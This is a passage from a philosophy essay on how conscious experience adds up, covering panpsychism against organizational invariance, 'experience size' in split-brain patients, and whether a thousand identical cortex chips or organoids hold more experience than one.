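Searle raises a similar difficulty for Zeki and Bartels when he asks who experiences all the microconsciousnesses. He argues that if we imagine breaking his experience into 17 parts, we are imagining 17 centres of consciousness, not one subject with 17 experiences.

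Some panpsychists, including Roelofs, reply that subjects can combine. Others hold that particles have no experience but have some property that produces it when the particles are arranged in the right way. This view, called panprotopsychism, avoids tiny subjects but gives up the idea that a brain's experience is a sum of its particles' experiences.

Miguel Ángel Sebastián argues in *What Panpsychists Should Reject* that panpsychism also conflicts with organizational invariance, although Chalmers is sympathetic to both. Suppose a woman with a headache is looking at a red apple, and we replace her neurons with devices that do the same jobs. The devices could be made of transistors or vacuum tubes, so the number and arrangement of their particles could be quite different. If her experience changes or disappears, organizational invariance is false. If it stays the same, the inner nature of the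 particles seems not to help determine what she experiences.

A panpsychist could reply that the particles' inner nature determines whether there is any experience, while their organization determines which experience it is. Sebastián answers that this removes the main motivation for panpsychism, which was supposed to explain why an exact duplicate of our world, inner natures included, couldn't lack the experiences we have. The revised view rules out a duplicate with no experience, but not one in which people have different experiences.

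Sebastián's other argument adapts the dancing qualia case. He imagines a world that physics would describe exactly as it describes ours, but in which some particles have an inner nature that doesn't support experience. In this world, Marta has a terrible headache. A switch replaces the relevant circuit in her brain with a physically identical one made of these particles. Her pain vanishes, yet she still believes she has it. People in that world could have all the evidence we have, so Sebastián argues that panpsychists can't assume our world is different. They therefore lose their reason to trust Chalmers's arguments for organizational invariance.

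A panpsychist could answer that a world with one kind of inner nature is simpler than a world with two kinds that behave identically, and that we often prefer the simpler of two hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well. The argument about replacing neurons is harder to answer. A panpsychist who accepts organizational invariance must say that the contents of a person's experience depend on how the particles are organized, not on what each particle contributes by itself.

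Amounts of experience could still be additive. A chip with twice as many particles as the brain it copied might have twice as much of the same experience. Organizational invariance wouldn't rule this out, because it concerns only what experiences are like. But it is hard to believe that making the chip's wires thicker would double its pain.

### Is half a brain worth half as much?

Philip Trammell suggests in *Experience size* (2024) that one experience can be bigger than another without being more intense. If your left arm aches and then your right arm starts to ache just as much, you feel worse, though neither ache is stronger than the first one was. Similarly, closing an eye shrinks your visual field somewhat without dimming what the other eye sees.

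Trammell and Bob Fischer disagree about what this implies for split-brain patients. Both assume that the surgery leaves two subjects, each of whom feels one side of the body. Bayne instead prefers an account with one stream of experience whose contents switch between the hemispheres.

Suppose we put such a patient in an ice bath that would cause a person with an intact brain 1 unit of suffering. As Trammell understands Fischer's view, each of the patient's two subjects would suffer about 0.99 units, for a total of 1.98. Trammell thinks each experience would be about half as big, for a total of about 0.99. The interaction term $I$ between the hemispheres is therefore about −0.98 on Fischer's view and +0.01 on Trammell's.

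Trammell finds it suspicious that cutting a brain in two could nearly double the suffering. If we kept cutting, the total would have to fall eventually, since a pile of disconnected neurons has no experience. But the number of living flatworms can also rise and then fall this way when we cut one in half and then keep cutting until only single cells are left.

A comment on Trammell's essay, by someone who worked on Rethink Priorities' research into conscious subsystems, gives a better reason to doubt that size matters. We feel a pain in a particular place, but its unpleasantness may not be spread over the body in the same way. If so, a larger field of sensation wouldn't necessarily contain more suffering.

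In a passage that Fischer and colleagues quote, Carl Shulman considers an additive view on a smaller scale, in which each act of detecting an edge or telling two colours apart contributes a little visual experience. The dilemma about neurons also applies to the small circuits that do this work. Either each circuit has some experience by itself, or it contributes only when connected to the rest of a conscious brain. In the second case, an isolated visual area could detect thousands of edges without experiencing anything.

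### Would a thousand fragments matter more than one?

Suppose a laboratory has a thousand separate chips, each an exact copy of the same piece of cortex in the same state. Because the chips don't affect one another, the weaker kind of additivity is enough to imply that together they have a thousand times as much experience as one chip, and so none if a single chip has none.

If we give each chip a 1% chance of having experience, the expected number of conscious chips is ten. But organizational invariance implies that either all the chips have experience or none does, so there is still a 99% chance that none does. If the chances were independent, at least one chip would almost certainly have experience. Organoids are somewhere in between, because they differ from one another but share most of the features that make us unsure whether they have experience.

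Zuboff would deny that a thousand identical chips have more experience than one, since he thinks identical experiences are a single experience. Bostrom's objections to that view seem strong. Even if Zuboff is right, his view wouldn't apply to a thousand organoids whose experiences, if any, differed.

More experience doesn't always matter more morally. If the chips had only a faint visual experience that was neither pleasant nor unpleasant, a thousand chips might matter no more than one. If they were in pain, a utilitarian who adds up welfare would count a thousand equal pains as a thousand times as bad as one. Tomasik (2015), in *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation*, doubts that minds are separate enough to add up this way, because large minds may contain smaller ones and blur into one another. This is a serious problem for counting subjects within a brain, but much less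 so for counting them across unconnected chips.

If someone wired the chips together, we could no longer calculate the total experience by multiplying one chip's by a thousand. The connected system might have experiences that no single chip could have, or it might contain the same thousand subjects as before. Under the exclusion postulate, the total could fall. In the example with two pairs of units, restoring the second link that we cut turns two subjects that score 5 each into one that scores 6, so the total drops from 10 to 6.
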